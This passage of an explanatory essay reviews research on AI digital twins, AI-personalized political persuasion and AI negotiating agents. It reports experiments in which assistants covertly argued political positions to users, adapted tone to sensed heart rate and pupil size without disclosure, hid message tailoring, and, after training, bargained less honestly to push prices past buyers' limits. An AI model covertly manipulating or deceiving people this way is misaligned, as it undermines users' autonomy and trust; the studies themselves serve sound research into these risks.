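| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A model's accuracy in predicting a person's answers can exceed the person's own consistency. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If they are asked twice, their answers will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 90% / 82%, or about 110%.

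Sellers of predictions seldom mention the base rate. Pre/Dicta claims to predict judges' rulings with 86% accuracy, but a buyer cannot tell how good that is without knowing how often the more common ruling occurs. If judges deny 80% of motions, always predicting a denial would be right 80% of the time.

Covering two thirds of the distance is still an achievement, and it depended on what people said about themselves at length. Twins given only demographics did barely better than guessing the most common answer, and twins given short self-descriptions written by the participants did no better than that. The interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality scores, but not of choices in economic games with real money, such as how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. In those games, the participants' own answers two weeks later were off by 0.21, compared with 0.27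 for twins given demographics and 0.29 for twins given interviews and surveys. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that a two-hour interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person, though it seems to be enough for a sense of their attitudes.

### New questions and familiar ones

Twins do much worse when the questions are unlike anything in their data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

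Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answered 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The full twins scored 0.748 on average, which is much less impressive than it appears because random answers scored 0.629. Twins with only demographic data scored 0.746, and a language model with no personal data scored 0.734.

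Peng and colleagues also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins put people in the right order. In their example, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A pair of twins that answers 3 and 3 is off by one for each person, and so is a pair that answers 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. The order matters more for tailoring a message, since the sender needs to know who differs from whom.

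The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.197, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone. We can convert these correlations into something like q. If the answers of both the people and the twins follow a bell curve, a twin with correlation r will place a person in the correct half of the population with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 56% for a correlation of 0.197 and just under 55% for 0.145, so the 500 answers raised the probability by less than two percentage points over a handful of demographic facts. Correlations were lower for political questions. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1, which the researchers had used to build the twins.

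Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much better results from ordinary survey data in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households for decades about topics such as work, family and spending. Their best accuracy, measured in the same way, was 78.8%, only four points higher than Peng and colleagues'. But their best correlation was 0.59, three times as high, which by the same formula puts a person in the correct half 70% of the time.

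The likely reason is that the test questions came from the same survey as the data. Someone's answers about their job and household are a good guide to their other answers on those subjects, and these circumstances change slowly. More data improved the predictions, but with diminishing returns. The model also did better with the person's actual answers than with a written summary of the person, so campaigns or companies that condense their records into short profiles may be losing information.

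Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same dependence on relevance. A selection of personality-related data predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well as all the data they had on each person. On 17 tasks about reasoning and judgment, accuracy was around 70%, but most correlations between the twins' answers and the real people's on single questions were below 0.3, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations were much higher when Zhang and Ma compared each twin with its person across a whole set of questions. This is partly the base-rate problem again, since nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than with others.

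Zhang and Ma's twins were also too rational. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it even when refusing is more dangerous. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused, depending on the model. A twin that rarely makes this mistake would be little help to a lawyer or campaign trying to find where a particular person's judgment goes wrong.

Social media posts are easier to collect than a two-hour interview, but they seem to be much less useful for predicting what a person will do or say. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people with average scores and often gave middling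 answers for people at the extremes, whom a persuader would most want to treat differently. Given a person's actual personality scores, GPT-4 could answer in character fairly well, so for that model the difficulty was inferring personality from the posts. These were older models, and current ones may extract more, but the result gives little support to products that infer a negotiator's psychology from a LinkedIn page.

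### What makes a person predictable

The best data for predicting a person's decision are their earlier decisions of the same kind. The French judges had each ruled on hundreds of custody disputes, and the German respondents had answered hundreds of questions from the same survey. Long interviews work nearly as well for predicting attitudes they touch on. Individual data become less useful as the new decision differs more from what they cover, until the twin predicts little better than a stereotype based on the person's age, education and politics.

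Some decisions are also easier to predict than others, whoever makes them. A custody judge has three main options, and the parents' requests may rule out one or two. In a divided Supreme Court case, a justice hears good arguments on both sides from lawyers and colleagues, and predictions based on the justice's profile are right perhaps two times in three.

Strong habits make a person easier to predict if the record shows them directly. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of asylum rulings, in which a model scored an F1 of 89.8% on all judges and 93.8% on six judges chosen because they granted asylum unusually often or rarely. Counting a judge's past rulings is enough to reveal a grant rate near zero. By contrast, Facebook users with extreme personalities were hard to predict because a model had to infer the extreme from their writing.

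By these standards, experienced judges in a busy field are the best subjects. A campaign usually has a voter's demographics and perhaps a party registration, which often predict the vote but are much less useful for predicting the voter's opinion on a new issue. Negotiators may be even harder to predict. The lowest price a seller will accept is a decision about money, it may differ in every deal, and the seller has a good reason to keep it out of any record.

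## Whether knowing the voter makes a message more persuasive

A campaign's gain from knowing a voter depends on q and on d, the difference in response. Researchers can't easily observe d directly, because hearing one argument can change how a person responds to a rival one. Instead, they randomly assign people to receive either a tailored message or a general one, then compare how far each group's opinions move. The difference between the groups is the personalization gain.

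Much of the public worry about the practice comes from Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm had used a personality quiz to obtain data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and its executives boasted that they could fit political messages to each voter's psychology. Britain's Information Commissioner investigated and reported in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods. Its models were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data had been used to build them, and some of its own staff doubted their reliability. The commissioner also found that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early inquiries, although many press reports had linked it to the result. The firm did misuse personal data, but there is no good evidence that its profiles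 changed votes.

Campaigns also use voter data for the simpler purpose of locating their supporters. According to *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, more than 70 political parties hired a Dutch foundation that did this by combining poll results with municipal data. This helps a party decide where to canvass, but not what to say to each voter.

### The skeptics' case

Skeptics argue that most of a message's persuasive effect comes from a good general argument, so rules aimed at profiling miss the main risk. An early large test with a language model, Hackenburg and Margetts's *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), supports them. The researchers recruited 8,587 people and gave their self-reported demographic and political details to GPT-4, which wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some people got a message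 based on their real details, some got one based on false details, and others got the best general message GPT-4 could write. The researchers told GPT-4 to let the details guide its arguments, tone and style but never to mention them, so that readers would not notice the tailoring.

The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the general ones by 6.20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time, so the result gives no sign that tailoring helps and does not show that it hurts. Changing the number or type of personal details made no difference.

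Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether tailoring or conversation makes AI-written arguments more persuasive. In May 2024 they surveyed 1,862 Americans about immigration and 1,819 about the place of teachers' own political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing position using a single general message, a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points compared with control groups. The tailored message did no better than the general one, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points, so they could have missed a smaller one.

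To check the messages, Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize the core argument of each text, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four methods. GPT-4 had changed the presentation to suit the person but mostly kept the same argument. The researchers wanted this so that no method would have better arguments than another, but it also means that their experiments provide little evidence about what a campaign could gain by choosing a different argument for each voter.

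The most precise estimate comes from a 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, British adults recruited online had more than 91,000 conversations with AI models that tried to persuade them on 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reason the person gave for it, into the model's instructions.
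- They trained models on earlier conversations labeled with that information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They had a second model use the same information to pick, from a set of possible replies, the one most likely to persuade this person.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. No single method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

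If these figures carry over to real campaigns, a law that banned the use of personal data to tailor political messages, as the EU's rules on political advertising do in part, would leave about 95% of the persuasive effect in place. It would also do nothing about false claims, which can mislead voters even when everyone sees the same message. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

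*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depended on personalizing its arguments and on using facts and evidence. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, 2,118 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences were 9.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap was 1.6 points smaller when the chatbot did not personalize its arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 7.7 points smaller when it avoided facts and evidence.

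In the Polish experiment, the confidence interval for what personalization added runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6, so we cannot rule out that it contributed more than half of the effect. One result also counts against skeptics of personalization. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, his chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points relative to his rival's chatbot, and this effect disappeared without personalization. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, and if anything their results pointed the other way. With so many comparisons, the turnout result may be a fluke, but personalization could plausibly help more with getting supporters to vote than with changing opponents' minds.

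### What a small gain implies about d

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take their gain of 0.43 points as evidence that people differ little in how they respond to political messages. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the profiles were. The formula from the beginning gives the gain as (q − 1/2) × d. If the profiles were perfect (q = 1), d would be 0.86 points, and voters would respond almost alike.

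If the profiles picked the right argument only 55% of the time, d would have to be 8.6 points. The suitable argument would then move people by 12.8 points and the other by 4.2, for the same average of 8.5. Voters would differ a great deal, but the model would be bad at matching arguments to them.

A q of 55% is plausible. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested reached about that figure when given a few demographic facts, although they were predicting survey answers, not responses to arguments. The models in the British experiments were also given each person's opinion and the reason for it, which should be more useful. Nobody measured q in any of these experiments, so a small gain shows that current personalization methods add little but leaves open whether a better profile would add more.

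### Experiments that favor personalization

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that people cite most often as proof of AI microtargeting. The researchers had 900 people debate political and social questions online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly paired each person with GPT-4 or another human and told the person which side to defend. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

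When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when two humans debated without the facts. This means that when GPT-4 and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time.

This comparison changes two things at once, because it replaces a human with an AI and also adds personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. Their *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, changed the P value to 0.07 because they had used the wrong reference group in the calculation. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 49%, but the confidence interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. Only 150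 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to determine whether the facts made it more persuasive. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

Psychological profiles may be more useful than demographic ones. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes experiments by Matz and colleagues, who had ChatGPT match messages to people's personality traits or political ideology. In marketing, politics and health, people found the matched messages more persuasive than general ones and were willing to pay or donate more.

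*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for donations. Personalized appeals raised more money than general ones in the second study but not in the first, perhaps because the second matched the writers more closely to the recipients. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones, as the formula predicts when q is below one half. Campaigns that buy old or inaccurate voter data run the same risk, since a message written for a churchgoing grandmother may put off the student who now lives at her address.

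The gain from targeting may also vary by issue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describe an earlier experiment by Tappin and others on two policies. Targeted and randomly chosen messages both changed opinions on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions on a policy related to immigration. One possible reason is that few people have firm views on basic income, so almost any reasonable argument is new to them, while most have already heard the usual arguments about immigration.

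Researchers have studied this question surprisingly little. Only one of the studies included in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly tested personalization.

### Persuasion outside the survey

People who are paid to read a political message give it more attention than people scrolling through their phones. For this reason, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues ran real advertisements on Meta's platforms in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild* (2026). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaMA 3.1 adapt the ads to four demographic groups by changing the tone, adding themes that might interest the group, or emphasizing different parts of the source material. The personalized ads did not get significantly more engagement than general ones, and certain kinds of personalization got less in some groups. Survey ratings of an ad's appeal also did not reliably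 predict what users did when they saw it.

These ads were tailored to groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about messages based on one person's record. In the experiment, Meta's software, which decides who sees each ad, showed the adapted ads to up to 8% more of the intended audience, even though the researchers had not asked it to target anyone. An advertiser can therefore reach a particular group to some extent just by writing for it, without handling personal data.

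Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's opinions during ordinary use. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, recruited registered voters in three states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In the first group, the assistant looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view of universal basic income. The second and third groups used an ordinary assistant, but people in the third also had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

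The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations (about half a point). The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have moved about 1% of voters and the open conversation 21%.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten people never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When the assistant did raise it, the sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open assistant. People whose habits gave the covert assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest,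 but their views did not shift more.

Covert persuasion had worked in an earlier week, so secrecy itself was not the obstacle. The researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which quietly presented social media favorably to some of them. Those participants' attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject at length.

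The experiment does not measure how much personalization adds to persuasion. The covert assistant knew which side each person was on, and many participants had provided a summary of their preferences from another AI model, but there was no comparison group whose information was withheld from the assistant. The experiment does add to the skeptics' case by suggesting that reaching people may matter more than knowing them. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. The texting campaigns described earlier also have trouble reaching people, since only about one text in a hundred leads to a conversation.

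Familiarity could still change this. People may trust an assistant they have used for years more than one they have used for a month, and may bring it their political questions. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of changing only its instructions. Both would make covert influence stronger, though participants in this experiment already rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

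### Adapting to the body

A profile usually describes lasting traits, but a system can also respond to how someone feels in the moment. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two, the model received the measurements along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without saying so. Participants did not learn about this until halfway through the session.

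Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position, on a seven-point scale, when the chatbot was adaptive. They moved at least one point toward it in 25 of 47 conversations with the adaptive chatbot, compared with 12 of 46 with the ordinary one. Before disclosure, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. After disclosure, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but disclosure always came after the second conversation, so participants may just have been getting tired or bored.

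It is unclear whether the bodily signals were responsible, because Wei and colleagues switched on the measurements and the instruction to adapt at the same time. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both, in 15% with only the instruction, and in 3% with only the measurements. This shows that the combination changed the model's replies, but not that the model identified anyone's emotions correctly.

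The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, with about 68% of its replies containing a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary one. People may simply find a chatbot more persuasive when it makes its case instead of asking them questions. A better test would give the model another person's heartbeat and keep everything else the same. If the chatbot were just as persuasive, the listener's own signals would be adding nothing.

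The result is still worth following up because it doesn't require a long record of the person. A lawyer watches a judge's face for signs of impatience, and a headset or a watch could detect signs that the judge doesn't know about. These could include pupil size, which people can't choose the way they choose what they write to a chatbot.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that Hackenburg and Margetts, Argyle and colleagues, and Salvi and colleagues all relied mainly on a few demographic and political facts. Park and colleagues found that twins with only demographics barely beat guessing the most common answer, so it is unsurprising that a model with similar facts struggles to find the right argument. Argyle and colleagues say that background information that is harder to get might matter more than what they used. For example, someone who lost a job to a factory closure might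 respond to an argument about trade that would bore a neighbor of the same age, sex and party. None of these experiments compared the same model with and without a long history of a person's messages.

The general message also varied in strength. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to write the most persuasive general message it could, which left tailoring little room to improve on it. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Without personal data, it did not persuade people on average, and they tended to end the debate more attached to the side they had argued for, so tailoring had a weaker argument to improve on. A campaign deciding whether to pay for profiles would want to compare tailored messages with a strong general one, because it can already get that from any good model for almost nothing.

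The difference between tailored and general messages is less clear in a conversation. The British participants talked with the AI for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so even a model with no profile could learn why they held their views and respond to their objections. This may be why those conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. It may also partly explain why the gain from personalization was small, since a profile helps less when people explain themselves anyway. In that case, the experiment underestimates how much it helps to know the person, because the comparison group's chatbot was also learning about them. However, Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for six-turn conversations, so dialogue is not always more persuasive.

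A ban on buying voter data would not affect a chatbot that asks voters what worries them. The skeptics are right that such a ban would leave most of the persuasive effect in place, but some of the remaining effect may still come from tailoring.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. It is easier to get people to find a message persuasive than to change their minds, and harder still to get them to act. The wearable-sensor experiment found a larger effect on how persuasive people thought the chatbot was than on their opinions. Wei and colleagues also mention studies of charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they gave. The gain from personalization in one of the two donation studies is therefore stronger evidence than a higher rating would be. In elections, the outcome that matters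 is the vote, which none of these experiments could observe.

Finally, small experiments produce more erratic results. With 150 people in each group, an estimated gain is significant only if it is large, whether because the true gain is large or because of luck. The British experiments were big enough to detect a gain of less than half a point, so their estimate deserves the most weight for the average voter and the kinds of data researchers have tried so far.

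### From voters to judges and officials

These experiments used members of the public, most of whom had nothing at stake. Any of these results could be different for a judge, a minister or the head of an agency.

A judge's profile is likely to be better, because judges leave long records of reasoned decisions. Whether this helps an advocate depends on d. The best model that Zheng and colleagues tested on Supreme Court justices would add six points to the advocate's chance of winning if d were 30 points, but less than one point if d were four.

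In some cases, d may be larger for judges than for voters. A voter can accept an argument about cost one day and an argument about fairness the next. A judge who has written for twenty years that only the text of a statute counts has publicly committed to rejecting arguments from its purpose, though the same arguments might persuade another judge. When the law clearly settles a case, d should be close to zero, because both judges ought to reach the same result whatever the lawyer emphasizes.

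General arguments may be less persuasive to expert decision-makers than to voters. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI models persuade largely by supplying many pieces of information, and they cite research showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. A chatbot can tell most people something new about pension policy, but this is harder with a judge who has heard hundreds of pension cases, and opposing counsel will be there to point out any invented statistic. If general information is less persuasive, choosing the right argument for the judge could account for a larger share of the remaining influence, even if the total is smaller.

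Getting the attention of a judge or an official is less of a problem than getting attention was with the covert assistant or is with campaign texts. A judge has to read the briefs and listen to the hearing, and an official deciding on a permit has to consider the application, so someone trying to influence them can count on being heard, often more than once.

A half-point gain is worth paying for in a campaign because it is spread over millions of people, but a company with a billion-dollar case before a single judge might gladly pay for a three-point improvement in its chances. The company would learn little from the average voter's response, and it could not run an experiment on the judge, who will decide the case only once. To find out whether tailoring works on judges, researchers could give many judges the same invented case, with briefs written either for the individual judge or for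 judges in general, and compare the rulings.

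## Whether knowing the other side wins negotiations

A negotiator wants to know the other side's priorities, its alternatives if the talks fail, and its reservation price, which is the worst deal it would accept. The alternatives largely determine the reservation price. For example, a seller with a firm offer of $225,000 from another buyer has no reason to take less.

Suppose a house seller would accept as little as $225,000 and a buyer would pay up to $235,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so they have a $10,000 gain to divide. If neither knows the other's limit, they may well settle near $230,000 and gain about $5,000 each. A buyer who learns the seller's limit can offer $226,000 and refuse to go higher. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains $9,000 and the seller $1,000. The total gain is still $10,000, but $4,000 has moved from the seller to the buyer.

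Learning each other's priorities can make both sides better off. Suppose a home buyer and seller have agreed on a price but not on the moving date or roof repairs. Moving later would save the seller $6,000 in rent and cost the buyer $1,000. A repaired roof is worth $5,000 to the buyer and would cost the seller, whose brother is a roofer, $2,000. Meeting halfway on both points would leave each $2,000 ahead. If they know each other's priorities, the seller can repair the whole roof in return for the later date, which would leave each $4,000 ahead.

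The buyer could also exploit the same knowledge by demanding the roof and a $3,000 discount in return for the late date. The seller would then gain only $1,000 and the buyer $7,000. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) calls finding the better trade "value discovery" and taking a larger share of its gains "value capture."

### The Salesforce car-purchase study

Cosentino and colleagues at Salesforce tested whether AI agents get better deals when they know the other side's preferences. A language model played both the buyer and the seller of a car, negotiating ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, color, interior, warranty, service and accessories. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. They ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, revealing the other side's preferences to neither agent, only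 the buyer, only the seller, or both.

Informed agents received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. They were also advised to demand something for every concession and offer just enough for the other side to accept. In the results, 0 is the point at which a side would walk away and 1 is its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
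|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing only the buyer changed very little. When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but chance alone would produce a change as large as the seller's nearly one time in ten. It is therefore safer to conclude that the information did not help the seller than that it hurt the seller.

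The informed agents were mostly right about the other side's preferences. In one negotiation, the informed buyer correctly wrote in its reasoning, before any offer, that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service. By the middle of the talks, over 70% of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to sellers were right. Informed sellers became accurate more slowly.

To see how agents used this knowledge, the researchers compared each offer with the same agent's previous one:

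**concession = Σ max(0, b × Δ)**

**own gain = (1/K) × Σ (s × Δ)**

Here Δ is the change in a term. The first sum covers the terms that the agent mentions in its reasoning as mattering to the other side, and b is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers. The second sum covers the K terms that matter most to the agent itself, and s is the direction the agent prefers. A seller who cuts the price in return for a later delivery date makes a concession but may still have a positive own gain. If the seller asks for nothing in return, the own gain is negative.

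When agents made concessions, their own gain was usually around zero or negative. In conditions where only one side was informed, the informed side's gain tended to be lowest.

Sellers seem to have treated the buyer's wishes as concessions to make. They generally moved toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. When the two preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer's preference prevailed 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who did not. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

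The instructions may have encouraged this generosity. They told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth taking, which conflicts with the advice to hold out for something in return.

In a second experiment, agents had to write a trade plan before each offer, naming a term to concede, a term to demand and a package that combined them. Among informed pairs, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Both proposals were sensible trades, but the second undid the first. The agents could propose trades but did not build on them over several turns.

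The formula for the personalization gain assumes that whoever has a profile uses it to choose the best move. Here the researchers supplied an accurate profile, but the informed side still gained little or nothing. Information helped the two sides jointly, as in the roof example, but only slightly. Their combined score rose from 1.096 when neither was informed to 1.148 when both were.

Cosentino and colleagues ran their experiments with Qwen3-235B and repeated them with DeepSeek-R1. Informing only the seller again helped the buyer and not the seller. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

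### What newer models do with the information

Some stronger models also do not gain from knowing the other side's reservation price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, bargain with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer and seller named prices at the same time in each of up to six rounds. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Informed agents knew both reservation prices, while uninformed agents knew only their own and the range containing the other's.

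The uninformed side did better with all five models, although bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the gain. With GPT-5.5, sellers got 41% of the gain when only they were informed and 67% when only the buyer was.

Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit about two thirds of the time, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. Because they didn't know the limit, they asked for too much, which worked like a tough bargaining position. Informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more. Each model negotiated only against itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether an informed model would do better against a person or a different model.

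Training can make an agent much better at using what it knows. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make as much money as possible as a buyer who knew both limits, facing an untrained seller who didn't. Training increased the buyer's share of the available gain by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the method. When neither side knew the other's limit, the same trained buyers improved by only 14 or 10 points. They had trained only in the first situation, which may explain part of the difference. Training also made the agents less honest. One model trained as a seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average by trading.

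In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained another small model on six kinds of negotiation and coordination, and its average results matched those of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Skill at anticipating what the other side would do next predicted how well a negotiation went, but skill at inferring what the other side wanted did not. This may help explain the Salesforce result. A seller who knows that the buyer loves luxury interiors still has to judge whether the buyer will walk away without one.

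In November 2026, Erdogan and colleagues published experiments on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, two copies of a model swapped goods in 90 invented markets. The researchers told each copy either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them. With exact values instead of rankings, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% of the maximum to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%.

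GPT-6 Sol's total fell partly because its agents used the exact values against each other. In markets where the second agent had more chances to profit at the first one's expense, knowing the exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11 percentage points and cut the first one's by more than 22. At least some of the newest models can therefore exploit detailed knowledge of the other side, although both sides had that knowledge here.

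Erdogan and colleagues also tested bargaining over a single price in which only one side knew the other's limit. They compared this with telling both sides only whether a profitable price existed. When the seller made one offer that the buyer could only accept or reject, knowing the buyer's limit raised the seller's gain with all ten models. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left sellers no better off with nine of the ten. A seller who can only accept or reject an offer has little use for the buyer's limit. In longer talks, the effect depended on the model.

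So knowing the other side's reservation price is most valuable to a negotiator who can make a final offer, as the house buyer did. In the rice experiment, both sides named prices at the same time and usually had more rounds left, which may be one reason knowing the reservation price helped so little.

Knowing preferences in detail becomes more useful when a deal has many parts. With ten kinds of goods to swap, knowing the other side's exact values increased total gains for nine of the ten models. For GPT-5.1, total gains rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum.

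In most of these experiments, the researchers gave agents accurate information, whereas a real negotiator usually has to infer it. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations in which AI agents nearly always reached agreement but lost 20.5% of the value they could have shared. In 76.6% of the deals, they failed to settle on the best option for an issue where both sides wanted the same thing. The models' guesses about the other side's preferences also shifted when the researchers changed only the guessing model's own interests. A lawyer who asks a model what the other side wants could get an answer skewed by the client's interests.

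### Bargaining with people

All of the experiments above had models on both sides, and people bargain differently. The limits in the house example come from an experiment with human buyers and sellers. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of that experiment with those of four small OpenAI models that negotiated with copies of themselves. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits. The models' typical prices ranged from $225,000, the least the seller would take, to $228,500. The models also adjusted poorly when one side had better alternatives or more time. These models are old, and newer ones may adapt better.

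*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions out of a sense of fairness, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. Anyone who plans to exploit a reservation price should therefore expect that a model might accept $226,000 for the house because that is better than no sale, but a human seller might refuse out of resentment, leaving the buyer with nothing.

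*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on profiling a human negotiator. In the study, 66 university students in Türkiye each negotiated twice over a shared holiday with a small humanoid robot that watched their faces and adjusted its demands. In one session the robot used a general model of facial expressions, and in the other it used a model that had adapted to that student during a six-minute practice negotiation and kept adapting during the session.

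Students made concessions in 37.4% of their moves with the personalized model and 28.1% with the general one. The robot's score rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the students' own scores did not change significantly. The gain is small, and it becomes uncertain if we count only each student's first session. The researchers found no evidence that the extra concessions explained the robot's higher score.

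The experiment also doesn't show that the robot understood the students' emotions better. The personalized model learned from the general model's labels, and nobody checked its readings against what the students felt. It mainly gave higher and more variable estimates of how excited or tense they were, which may have improved the robot's bargaining even if the estimates were wrong.

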